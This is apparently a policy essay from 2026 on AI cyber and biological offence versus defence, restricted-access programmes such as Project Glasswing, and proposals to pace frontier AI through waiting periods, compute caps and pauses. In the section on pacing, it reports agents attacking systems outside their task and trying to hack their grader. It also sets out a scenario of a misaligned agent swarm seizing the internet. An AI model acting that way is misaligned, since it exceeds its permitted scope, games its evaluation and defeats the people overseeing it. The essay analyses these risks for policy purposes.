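If a system has ten flaws and each side finds 5% of them, an attacker has a 39% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. That chance rises to 94% when each side finds half, then falls to about 9% when each finds 99%, because the defender has missed almost nothing. Someone who saw only the rise would conclude that better tools help attackers.

Defenders can get ahead sooner if they have better tools than attackers. They can study their own source code and legally use the best closed models, sometimes through trusted access before anyone else. If these advantages let the defender find 90% of the flaws while the attacker finds 60%, the attacker's chance of success is 46%, compared with 94% if both found 60%. Different AI models also increasingly find the same flaws, which helps a defender who finds and fixes them first.

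Defenders never reach the later stage if they can't fix enough of the flaws they find. If they fix a share f of those flaws, the attacker's chance of being able to use any given flaw becomes p(1 − fp). When f is a half or less, this chance rises with p, so better tools always help the attacker. With ten flaws, a 99% discovery rate and half of the discoveries fixed, the attacker is almost certain to get in. Better AI may already favour the defence at Mozilla. It probably doesn't at volunteer projects with a long queue of unfixed reports, or at the schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan describe as under-defended.

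Open-weight models can help some of these defenders too. AISI notes that an organisation can run one without sending any data to the developer, which matters to a hospital with confidential records. GLM-5.2 also cost less than half as much per task as the closed model it matched. But even with a cheap model, the hospital still has to change its systems, which is the slow part.

### Biology is different

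An attacker who wants to make a biological weapon can't download most of what they need. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, once a model has explained the science, the attacker must still obtain the materials, get access to specialised equipment and apply practical skill that people rarely write down. A failed experiment can also waste weeks of work and infect the person doing it, whereas a failed break-in may cost a hacker only a few dollars of computing. Unreliable AI is therefore much less useful for making biological weapons than for hacking, where attackers can tolerate failure more easily.

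Defenders can intervene at each of these steps. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check orders and refuse dangerous sequences. Kapoor and Narayanan favour such checks partly because they work whether or not the attacker used AI.

Other biological defences take much longer to build than a software patch. Mozilla can write a fix once and copy it to 200 million users, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and then given to people one at a time. Toner's suggestions include drugs that work against many viruses, factories that can quickly expand vaccine production, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. A country that needed five years to put these in place couldn't finish within a six-month buffer, so it would have to start years before the capability became widely available.

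Toner thought the buffer for one biological capability had already begun by early 2025. OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the safety nonprofit SaferAI found the open model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and cyber tasks. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks that could serve both research and weapons. The knowledge barrier is probably falling about as fast in biology as in computing, so preventing biological attacks depends more on the physical barriers.

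It is harder to tell whether those barriers are holding than whether computer defences are. Attackers probe computer networks every day, so defenders soon find out which protections fail. Biological attacks are so rare that several years without one would be weak evidence that the risk is low, and an epidemic could be the first clear evidence that the defences were too weak.

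## Can defensive and beneficial uses be sped up selectively?

A hospital can use an AI model to find weaknesses in its network, and a criminal can use the same model to break in. Speeding up AI adoption in general helps both. A selective policy would speed up the hospital's use and delay the criminal's.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general idea differential technological development in 2002. He argued that even if people eventually invent everything that can be invented, they can still influence the order. For example, it is better to have a vaccine before somebody engineers the disease. Adoption matters too, since a vaccine protects few until many people take it.

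Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants people to develop protective technologies faster, such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software. Buterin distrusts central authorities as well as attackers, so he prefers defences that work without anyone deciding who deserves them. Air filters meet that condition, but a model that finds software flaws can also help attackers, so AI companies have begun choosing which defenders can use such models.

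### What Project Glasswing has achieved

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to organisations whose software many others depend on. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

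People and automated tools had missed some of the early finds for years. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. Maintainers have patched both.

The June expansion added power, water and healthcare organisations and covered more than 15 countries. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect over 100 million people. In October the company moved existing members into a broader programme with three levels of access.

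Published results come from several counts. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports the two totals for verified flaws.

| What is counted | Number | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified flaws reported by some Glasswing partners | At least 129,000 | April to July |
| Verified flaws from Anthropic's open-source scans | 5,500 | April to October |
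| Candidates from those scans, before any checking | 37,966 | Up to 2 November |
| Known patches in open-source projects | 629 | Up to 2 November |
| Public vulnerability records credited to Anthropic | 442 | Up to early November |

More than 33,000 of the verified flaws are rated high or critical. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey. That estimate may be too high, since partners with a lot to report were probably more likely to answer.

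VulnCheck calls the open-source results underwhelming. Between September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidate flaws to its total, but the number marked "fixed" in its public ledger rose by only 15. The ledger seriously undercounts repairs, however. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) notes that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches in early September, so maintainers published about 200 more by November. Even at that rate, patching the rest of the 5,500 verified flaws would take almost four years.

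VulnCheck also worries that other people find flaws while Anthropic's reports are waiting. Maintainers had already patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, which supports this worry. The evidence VulnCheck cites, a rise in the ledger's duplicates from 2 to 1,670, is weaker. Anthropic (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of its own findings, so the increase mostly shows untidy reporting.

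The counts of serious flaws in open-source software are probably too high. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. As of May, reviewers had confirmed about 62% of the flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious, according to Anthropic. Both comparisons suggest reducing the model's count by around two fifths.

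Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 publicly recorded flaws. That is close to the usual rate for software vulnerabilities, although these flaws are newer and attackers have had less time to use them. We can't infer from the low number how many attacks Glasswing prevented, because an unexploited flaw may have been patched in time or may never have been useful to attackers.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it while withholding details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, because a description of an unpatched flaw could help an attacker. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so that people can later check that the company hasn't changed its report, but they can't judge whether the flaw was real until they see the report.

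Anthropic's initial support also paid mainly for the faster part of the work. Its credits were worth up to 25 times its donations. Credits pay for model use, but overworked maintainers need time to check reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Partners use Mythos Preview to write patches, but people still have to review them because AI-written patches can introduce new flaws.

### OpenAI's trusted access

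OpenAI uses trusted access to decide which users' requests a model should refuse. In an example from *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw, to check that a repair works. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a program that looks for vulnerable versions of the software. For a vetted defender, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit but refuses to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gives to a smaller group, can run it for authorised tests.

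OpenAI meant the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse less than GPT-5.5 without being much more capable. In June it released a full version that scored 85.6% on a cybersecurity test, where GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. It also launched Patch the Planet, a project with security companies, researchers and maintainers to repair open-source software.

GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is a much larger step. It built working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model using the same tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* explains that the company trained the model to stay within the limits researchers set. OpenAI initially offered it to only a few approved customers because it could be misused, Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI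 model amid growing alarm*.

The clearest sign that this access protects people is that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity, and Mozilla released fixes. The Linux result demonstrates the model's ability, but building an exploit for a known flaw doesn't by itself make anyone safer. Mozilla is an unusually capable defender, so we can't infer much from its success about how much a school or a small utility would benefit.

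### Turning access into protection

Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon, who study AI policy and cybersecurity, call the selective approach "differential access" and argue that it has to actively help defenders as well as limit attackers. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares restricted release to a quarantine. China kept COVID-19 largely under control for two years, but many elderly people remained poorly vaccinated, and a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. Similarly, keeping a model from attackers for six months does little for a hospital that doesn't improve its security in that time.

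Governments could first help companies that protect many customers, or services whose failure would do the most harm. The four flaws that attackers exploited most in 2024 were all in devices at the edge of company networks, so helping a few manufacturers could protect many organisations. Governments could also consider how long each service would take to recover. A power grid with good fail-safes might recover within hours, while repairing a water plant could take days.

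Somebody then has to turn the model into a tool that ordinary staff can use. ARPA-H, the US health research agency, is spending more than $40 million on a programme to find and patch flaws in hospital systems. One team is building simulated copies of hospital networks so engineers can test repairs without interrupting patient care.

Companies may not build such tools without public money. Suppose a tool for water utilities costs $10 million to develop, and 500 utilities would pay $10,000 each. The developer would lose $5 million. A government could make the project profitable by promising to buy another $6 million worth if the tool passed a test. It would owe nothing if the tool failed. Ee and Kraprayoon support purchase commitments of this kind. Governments would also need to buy faster for the tools to help within a short adaptation buffer. For example, letting many hospitals rely on one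 security review might save more time than a discount.

Small institutions also need people to install and supervise the tools. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest paying engineers to work at these institutions, perhaps through a national service programme. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion for subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships to protect essential services. The training and support address the shortage of staff, but OpenAI announced the commitment only in September, and much of the $1 billion may be discounts on its own products.

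### Who counts as a defender?

Vetting gives AI companies power over the security industry. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A security company with access may be able to build products that its competitors can't match. Vetting may protect the public, as the AI companies can claim, but charging for access gives them a reason to favour customers who can pay.

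Anthropic's October programme is open to more people. According to Anthropic, companies on its enterprise or developer plans can apply for any level, but independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply only for the most restricted one, which covers analysing flaws and responding to attacks. The next level adds penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

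On one set of 50 cybersecurity tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked 46 for users at the most restricted access level and none for users at the next level. The tasks were the same, so safety depended on whether Anthropic had judged the user correctly. A criminal could also steal an approved user's account, which is why OpenAI requires stronger login security for its most permissive models.

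Anthropic has also tried to share a model's results without giving people control of the model. In August it began letting business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their code and suggest repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that users can't instruct the model to write an exploit through this service. That makes misuse harder, but anyone can copy open-source code, and a list of its unpatched flaws would be useful to an attacker even without an exploit.

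These arrangements also favour some countries over others. The first Glasswing partners were mostly large US firms. People in poorer countries benefit when Microsoft or Apple repairs software they use, but this doesn't fix flaws in a locally built tax system or hospital database. To fix those, their governments would need local engineers as well as access to a model.

Even rich countries can't count on getting new models at the same time as the US. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of these 68 cases to regulation, mainly data protection law, and finds no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act caused any of them.

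Most of these delays probably mattered little for defence. The UK never waited for the highest-ranked model. The EU waited only once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, and software developers there could use the model immediately through a separate service. GovAI found no delays to public releases in the first five months of 2026, but several models went only to selected organisations. The US export controls on Fable and Mythos then interrupted access even for approved users. European defenders' access may therefore depend more on US security decisions than on their own regulators.

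### Tools for reasoning and coordination

AI tools that improve decision-making can also be sped up selectively. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has argued for speeding up tools that improve forecasting, help groups coordinate and help the public judge claims. A government might use them to notice a danger earlier or to check whether another country is keeping an agreement.

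Lizka Vaintrob thinks many people plan for advanced AI as if it will arrive in a world much like today's. Earlier AI systems might change that world first. If they helped governments understand evidence and work together better, people could be better able to handle more dangerous systems later.

The market may provide too few AI tools for forecasting and judging claims. A bank will pay for a forecast that helps it trade, but no single customer receives most of the benefit when millions of voters become better at judging claims. Public funding could help, although a government may still ignore a good forecast, just as it can ignore a human expert.

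These tools have dangerous uses too. A commenter on Vaintrob's post worries that an authoritarian government could get them first and use better strategic advice to keep power permanently, perhaps without the public knowing that the tools existed. A tool that helps companies coordinate could also help them form a cartel. Another commenter notes that checking whether a proposal concentrates power is often easier than writing one that doesn't. That favours people who want to prevent abuse, but only if they can see the proposal and know what to look for.

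### Restriction or resilience?

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather governments invest in resilience than restrict models. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on misuse, they warn that restriction creates a single point of failure, because a discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it. If society had not strengthened its defences, the damage would be greater "when the dam eventually breaks".

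The size of that shock depends on how long the restriction lasts. At the pace Lyptus Research estimates, when a six-month restriction ended, attackers would suddenly be able to automate hacking tasks about twice as long as before. After a two-year restriction, the tasks would be about 18 times as long. Gradual release would have given defenders experience with the stages in between. The warning therefore applies much more strongly to a long ban than to a short head start.

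Ee and Kraprayoon argue that defenders need some protected time because testing and installing repairs is slow. Kapoor and Narayanan also want governments to use any such time to prepare, so the two pairs disagree less about a delay of a few months than about what governments are likely to do with it.

An executive can restrict a model with one order, while resilience requires legislatures, agencies and thousands of institutions to spend money and cooperate. Kapoor and Narayanan think this makes restriction tempting even when it works less well. A government that failed to prepare might then extend the restriction, which would require controlling open-weight models and access to commercial ones. They compare this with the US government's attempts to limit encryption software. Officials feared encryption would help criminals, but it became the basis of secure online banking after courts and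 the government removed many of the limits.

Glasswing is some evidence that restriction doesn't have to make people complacent. The US Treasury urged major banks to test their systems before the public release of a Mythos-class model, and AI companies put much more money into defence in the months after the launch. But a company's warning that its model was dangerous helped prompt these efforts, and a quiet restriction might have led to much less preparation.

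The case for restriction is strongest when a release can't be reversed. A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, but if it has been too cautious with trusted access, it can admit more users the next day. Restriction also makes more sense when defences take a long time to build, as many biological defences do, provided someone is building them.

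## Which safety strategies follow from each view?

People who expect AI to change the world slowly can deal with many of its problems as they appear. People who expect AI research to speed itself up inside a laboratory want rules that apply there, before anyone releases a model. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects this difference explains much of the remaining disagreement over policy. She thinks many people who aren't very worried about catastrophe expect human-level AI soon but believe it will take much longer to transform the physical world.

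Current proposals range from spreading AI faster to pausing its development. OpenAI wants more people to use existing models, and Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to strengthen society's defences. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause but wants a legal limit on how quickly AI can help build better AI. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes tighter limits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal.

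| Strategy | Who favours it | Adoption gap | Internal-public gap | Open-weight lag | Belief it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster diffusion with resilience | OpenAI (diffusion), Kapoor and Narayanan (resilience) | Narrows | Little direct effect | Little direct effect | Most harm comes from how people use AI, and defences can improve in time |
| Iterative release | OpenAI | Widens at each release until users catch up | Narrows | May shorten, because rivals can train on a public model's answers | Lessons from one model apply to the next |
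| Delayed release with trusted access | Anthropic, for Mythos Preview | Grows more slowly, because it counts only released models | Widens | May lengthen | A head start for defenders is worth more than what outsiders lose |
| Slower capability development | Amodei, AI Futures Project | Narrows if people keep adopting AI | Depends on the rule | Shortens if open-weight developers slow down less | AI research could soon outrun human control, and people will use the extra time well |
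| Full pause | MIRI, Lifland | Narrows | Closes only if developers release what they have | Open models catch up unless their developers stop too | Nobody will soon know how to make much stronger models safe |

### Pacing the frontier

Pacing means slowing AI development without necessarily stopping it. The term spread after July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter, which 1,386 employees have signed, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They want governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, which they say no company or country can easily do alone.

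In September, Amodei (2026) called for using that option in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had little to study. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment.

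Amodei says he changed his mind for two reasons. AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

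His November essay outlines a law with five parts. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. They would have to wait before using a new model to improve future ones. The government could block a model that reached a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Unlike most of the rules Kwon and Casper examined, these would apply fully to models that a company never releases.

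### Waiting periods

Amodei suggests a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, that a government agency could extend substantially. During that time, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to make later models more capable. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their successors without human intervention or understanding. He does not want to ban every use of AI in research, since companies have used it for years for ordinary tasks such as writing code to filter data.

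annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how such a rule might operate. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. For a fixed number of days afterwards, it may use that version only for safety testing. The period could start at 10 days and rise to 90, because some faults take longer to find in more capable models. Training would continue in the meantime. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one version early, for example to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

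The AI Futures Project suggests a much longer delay. Under its rule, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could do AI research or help with it. A developer could sell a new model immediately but would have to wait nine months to use it in research, so customers would probably get it first. The project calls this a "negative internal-public gap". Outsiders would have months to discover a model's faults before it could pass them on to a successor, which is the order Lifland argued for in July. The rule would not force anyone to release a model, so a developer worried about misuse could still keep it from the public.

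The length of the wait matters a great deal at the current pace of progress. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a 14-day-old model has about 92% of the newest model's horizon, a difference researchers would hardly notice. The share falls to 68% after 60 days, 57% after 90 days, and 18% after nine months, which would put researchers more than two doublings behind.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on AI research needs audited accounts of how a company uses its computing power. Without them, a company could obey the limit on the chips that auditors can see and break it on the others. Auditors would have to know about all of the company's computers and decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

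### Rules on computing power

The AI Futures Project also proposes limiting how much computing power developers spend on making AI more capable. Developers would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else. This would be a drastic change for developers such as Anthropic, which in the first half of 2026 spent about four times as much on computing for research and development as on serving customers.

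Requiring companies to publish their code and results is meant to discourage them from disguising capability research as safety work. This could be hard for a regulator to detect, because much research improves both safety and capability, and the company knows more about its research than the regulator does. If the company has to publish, it pays the full cost of the disguised research while its competitors share the benefits. But companies might then keep their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant to their real models. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a minimum of about 5%, allowing some redactions, and raising it once the rule works.

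The minimum for customers has a loophole too. A developer could pay an outside company to use its models to produce training data, then buy the data. It could also train on records of customers' conversations. The proposal would ban both and enforce the ban through auditors inside the company and protection for whistleblowers.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a later, simpler version that would cap capability research at 15% of a company's computing power. In its example, a company uses 64% for capability research and 19% for serving customers before the cap. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds such caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, so the best policy might combine them.

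Safety research could also take its computing power from customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a case where development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, with most of the shift early on, lowers that chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. The starting risks are assumptions, and the results depend on how much one expects extra research to improve safety. Still, they give reason to doubt that more safety research must always mean less capability research. Customers would get less AI under this policy, whereas the AI Futures Project would give them more.

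Amodei's plan to block models that lack adequate safeguards relies more on judgement. In August the AI Futures Project considered a related rule ideal in principle. Independent assessors would keep each company's risk of existential catastrophe below a limit such as 1% per month. Even that limit would be extremely loose compared with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Lifland now prefers limits on computing power. Assessors can disagree about risk, companies can pressure them, and a government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. It is easier to check what share of a company's chips is used for research.

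### How much time would the rules buy?

Most available estimates of these policies come from versions of the AI Futures Project's mathematical model of how AI might speed up AI research.

| Policy | Modelled delay | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | The rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement |
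| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same milestones | Developers keep to it throughout the acceleration |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Other research continues |
| 15% cap on capability research | About a year to the intelligence explosion | The cap starts in January 2027 |

The first three estimates are Lifland's medians, from wide ranges. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's latest model to look further ahead and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

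These delays are short because researchers keep working during the wait, using a model that is only slightly worse. Suppose a new model would make research g times as fast as the previous one, and researchers have to wait w days to use it. The time they lose is:

w × (1 − 1/g)

A waiting period restrains research most when research is moving fastest. If a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, waiting 60 days to use it delays research by 20 days. These delays add up with each new model, so later milestones are pushed back further. This calculation works as long as building the next model takes longer than the wait. If models arrive faster than that, the waits overlap, and researchers always have to rely on models that are at least 60 days old.

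Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates how much a 14-day wait for each generation of Claude would delay humanity's loss of control. If that loss is six generations away and no progress happens during the waits, the delay is 84 days. If research continued during the waits and each generation made research 1.5 times as fast, the delay would be only 28 days. Häggström argues that even three months is a poor offer from someone who could stop building the technology.

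All these estimates are sensitive to assumptions about research. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) modified the AI Futures Project's model so that AI improves more slowly at judging which results will be valuable outside the laboratory. This one change delayed the predicted automation of nearly all white-collar work by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029, which is several times the effect of a 90-day wait.

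*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better algorithms depend on experiments, so extra AI researchers can't speed up progress much without extra chips. In its model, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of time horizons. At METR's latest pace, time horizons would then double about every seven months instead of every 3.6. The assumption makes limits on computing power look very effective, but it also rules out the rapid software-driven acceleration that the AI Futures Project most wants to prevent.

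### What Anthropic is doing

In November, Anthropic adopted a weaker version of Amodei's waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research aimed at making later ones more capable. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. He calls the 14-day period an experiment and may lengthen it. The company has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

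Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, including several senior leaders of capability research. Dozens had already moved, and the company has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Lifland's estimate of two or three days measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, and the staff move could matter more than that delay if those staff stay in their new jobs.

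Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. This widens the gap between internal and public access, while the 14-day wait for capability researchers narrows it slightly. Suppose the public has to wait ten weeks for a finished model. Anthropic's capability researchers wait two, so they get it eight weeks before the public instead of ten. Other staff can use it from the first day. To reverse the gap, as the AI Futures Project wants, Anthropic would have to make its researchers wait longer than its customers.

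### Would progress jump after a pause?

A common objection to pauses is that they create an overhang. While developers aren't allowed to train stronger models, chip makers keep improving their products and researchers keep finding better methods. When the pause ends, developers can immediately use both to train larger models, and capabilities "snap back" towards where they would have been without the pause.

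*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* explains why this could leave people worse off even if the snapback is only partial. Preparation is most useful during a critical window, when models are advanced enough for researchers to learn about a danger from them but not yet dangerous themselves. Suppose the window would normally last 12 months, and governments impose a six-month pause just before it opens. When the pause ends, developers quickly recover three months of the missed progress. The dangerous capability arrives three months later than it would have, but researchers get only nine months in the window instead of 12.

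If the pause instead happens inside the window, researchers get the six months of the pause plus the remaining nine, a total of 15. Nobody knows exactly when such a window opens, so the essay recommends limits that governments can tighten or relax as they learn more. Amodei's claim that today's models are a "gold mine" for alignment research implies that the window is already open. If he is right, waiting for a better moment also has a downside.

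A jump also isn't inevitable. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that fast progress follows a restriction only if developers can largely catch up with the old trend, and either the restriction ends suddenly or somebody evades it. A government could raise a limit gradually to avoid a sudden end. It could also restrict experiments as well as large training runs, so that researchers find fewer new methods. Anthropic's training delay does neither, which helps explain why Lifland estimates a net delay of only two or three days. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods and use them in January.

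These measures don't solve the problem of chips. Requiring a developer to use all its computing power for customers during a pause would put the chips to useful work, but the developer could move them back to research as soon as the rule ended. The AI Futures Project worries about this mainly in long international agreements, where unused research capacity would become "dry tinder" for a very fast acceleration if an agreement collapsed. It has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" as a deterrent. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, mentions a similar idea, in which countries would build data centres that the other side could attack if cooperation failed.

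A pause can also shrink a different overhang, the capability that already exists but is not yet used. While development stops, hospitals can install existing tools, firms can reorganise and maintainers can work through their patches. How much this helps depends on whether they use the time, and the slow progress of Project Glasswing's repairs suggests that many would also need money and staff.

### Who has to slow down?

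A company that slows down alone can lose its lead. Amodei considers Anthropic's six-week delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin reports that the day before he announced the delay, Google DeepMind attributed its latest Gemini model's gains to self-improvement.

Rivals may still have reasons to slow down together, even if none can force the others. In an example from Carlsmith, a country that builds superintelligence first runs a 50% risk of human extinction, while its less careful rival would run a 60% risk. If the rival is racing, the country has reason to race too. If both go slowly, the risk falls to 10%. Breaking away would raise it back to 50%, so the country might prefer to stay slow as long as the other side did. Each side would need to know the other was keeping its word, so audits and inspections are valuable even before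 anyone agrees to a limit. The argument fails if a leader doesn't believe in the danger.

The US might be able to slow down alone for a while. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei thinks US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project estimates a lead of four to eight months but thinks China would take about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying US models and methods. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the US can pace its AI development because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China.

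A year might be enough for Amodei's plan, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and so would probably require an agreement with China. Others want to stop without waiting for one. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop whatever its competitors do.

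### Choices that hold up and choices that reverse

Some measures make sense whether AI spreads slowly or speeds up its own development, such as better defences in hospitals and power companies. Independent evaluators and audited accounts of computing power would help governments find out which is happening. RAND recommends a similar strategy for the US. Clark (2026) summarises it in *Import AI 473* as spending money now to keep options open. The strategy includes spreading beneficial uses of AI, preparing for crises and developing ways to verify international agreements.

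A waiting period is also fairly sound under either view, because how much it slows research depends on how much AI speeds research up. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that bottlenecks outside the laboratory will keep progress gradual, a new model makes research only a little faster, so waiting to use it causes little delay. If the AI Futures Project is right, the rule takes effect when it is most needed. Narayanan already sees a fully automated research loop as a reasonable target for regulation. The two sides will probably disagree more about how long to wait, since nine months would deprive researchers of much better tools.

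Delaying a model's public release is a precaution if the main threat is misuse, but a risk if the main threat is the model's influence on its successors. Also delaying the model's use in internal research would avoid much of this conflict.

Reserving 70% of computing power for customers slows research, which is what the AI Futures Project wants, but it also gives developers a strong reason to cut prices and push AI into more workplaces. Someone who thinks most harm comes from careless use would see this wider adoption as speeding up the dangerous part of the transition.

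A ban on new data centres would slow both AI research and adoption. Someone who relies on slow diffusion for safety might welcome the slower adoption, but *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* considers it a drawback, because using weaker AI gives institutions practice before stronger systems arrive. The ban would also hold back specialised scientific systems that pose little risk.

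The disagreement matters most for decisions about a long pause. If bottlenecks outside the laboratory would have kept AI under control anyway, a ten-year pause could delay medical treatments that would have saved many lives. If those bottlenecks would have failed and alignment takes ten years to solve, a shorter pause might only postpone the loss of control. Carlsmith argues for "building the brakes" before anyone knows which is true, while continuing the technical work that would make it safe to end a pause.
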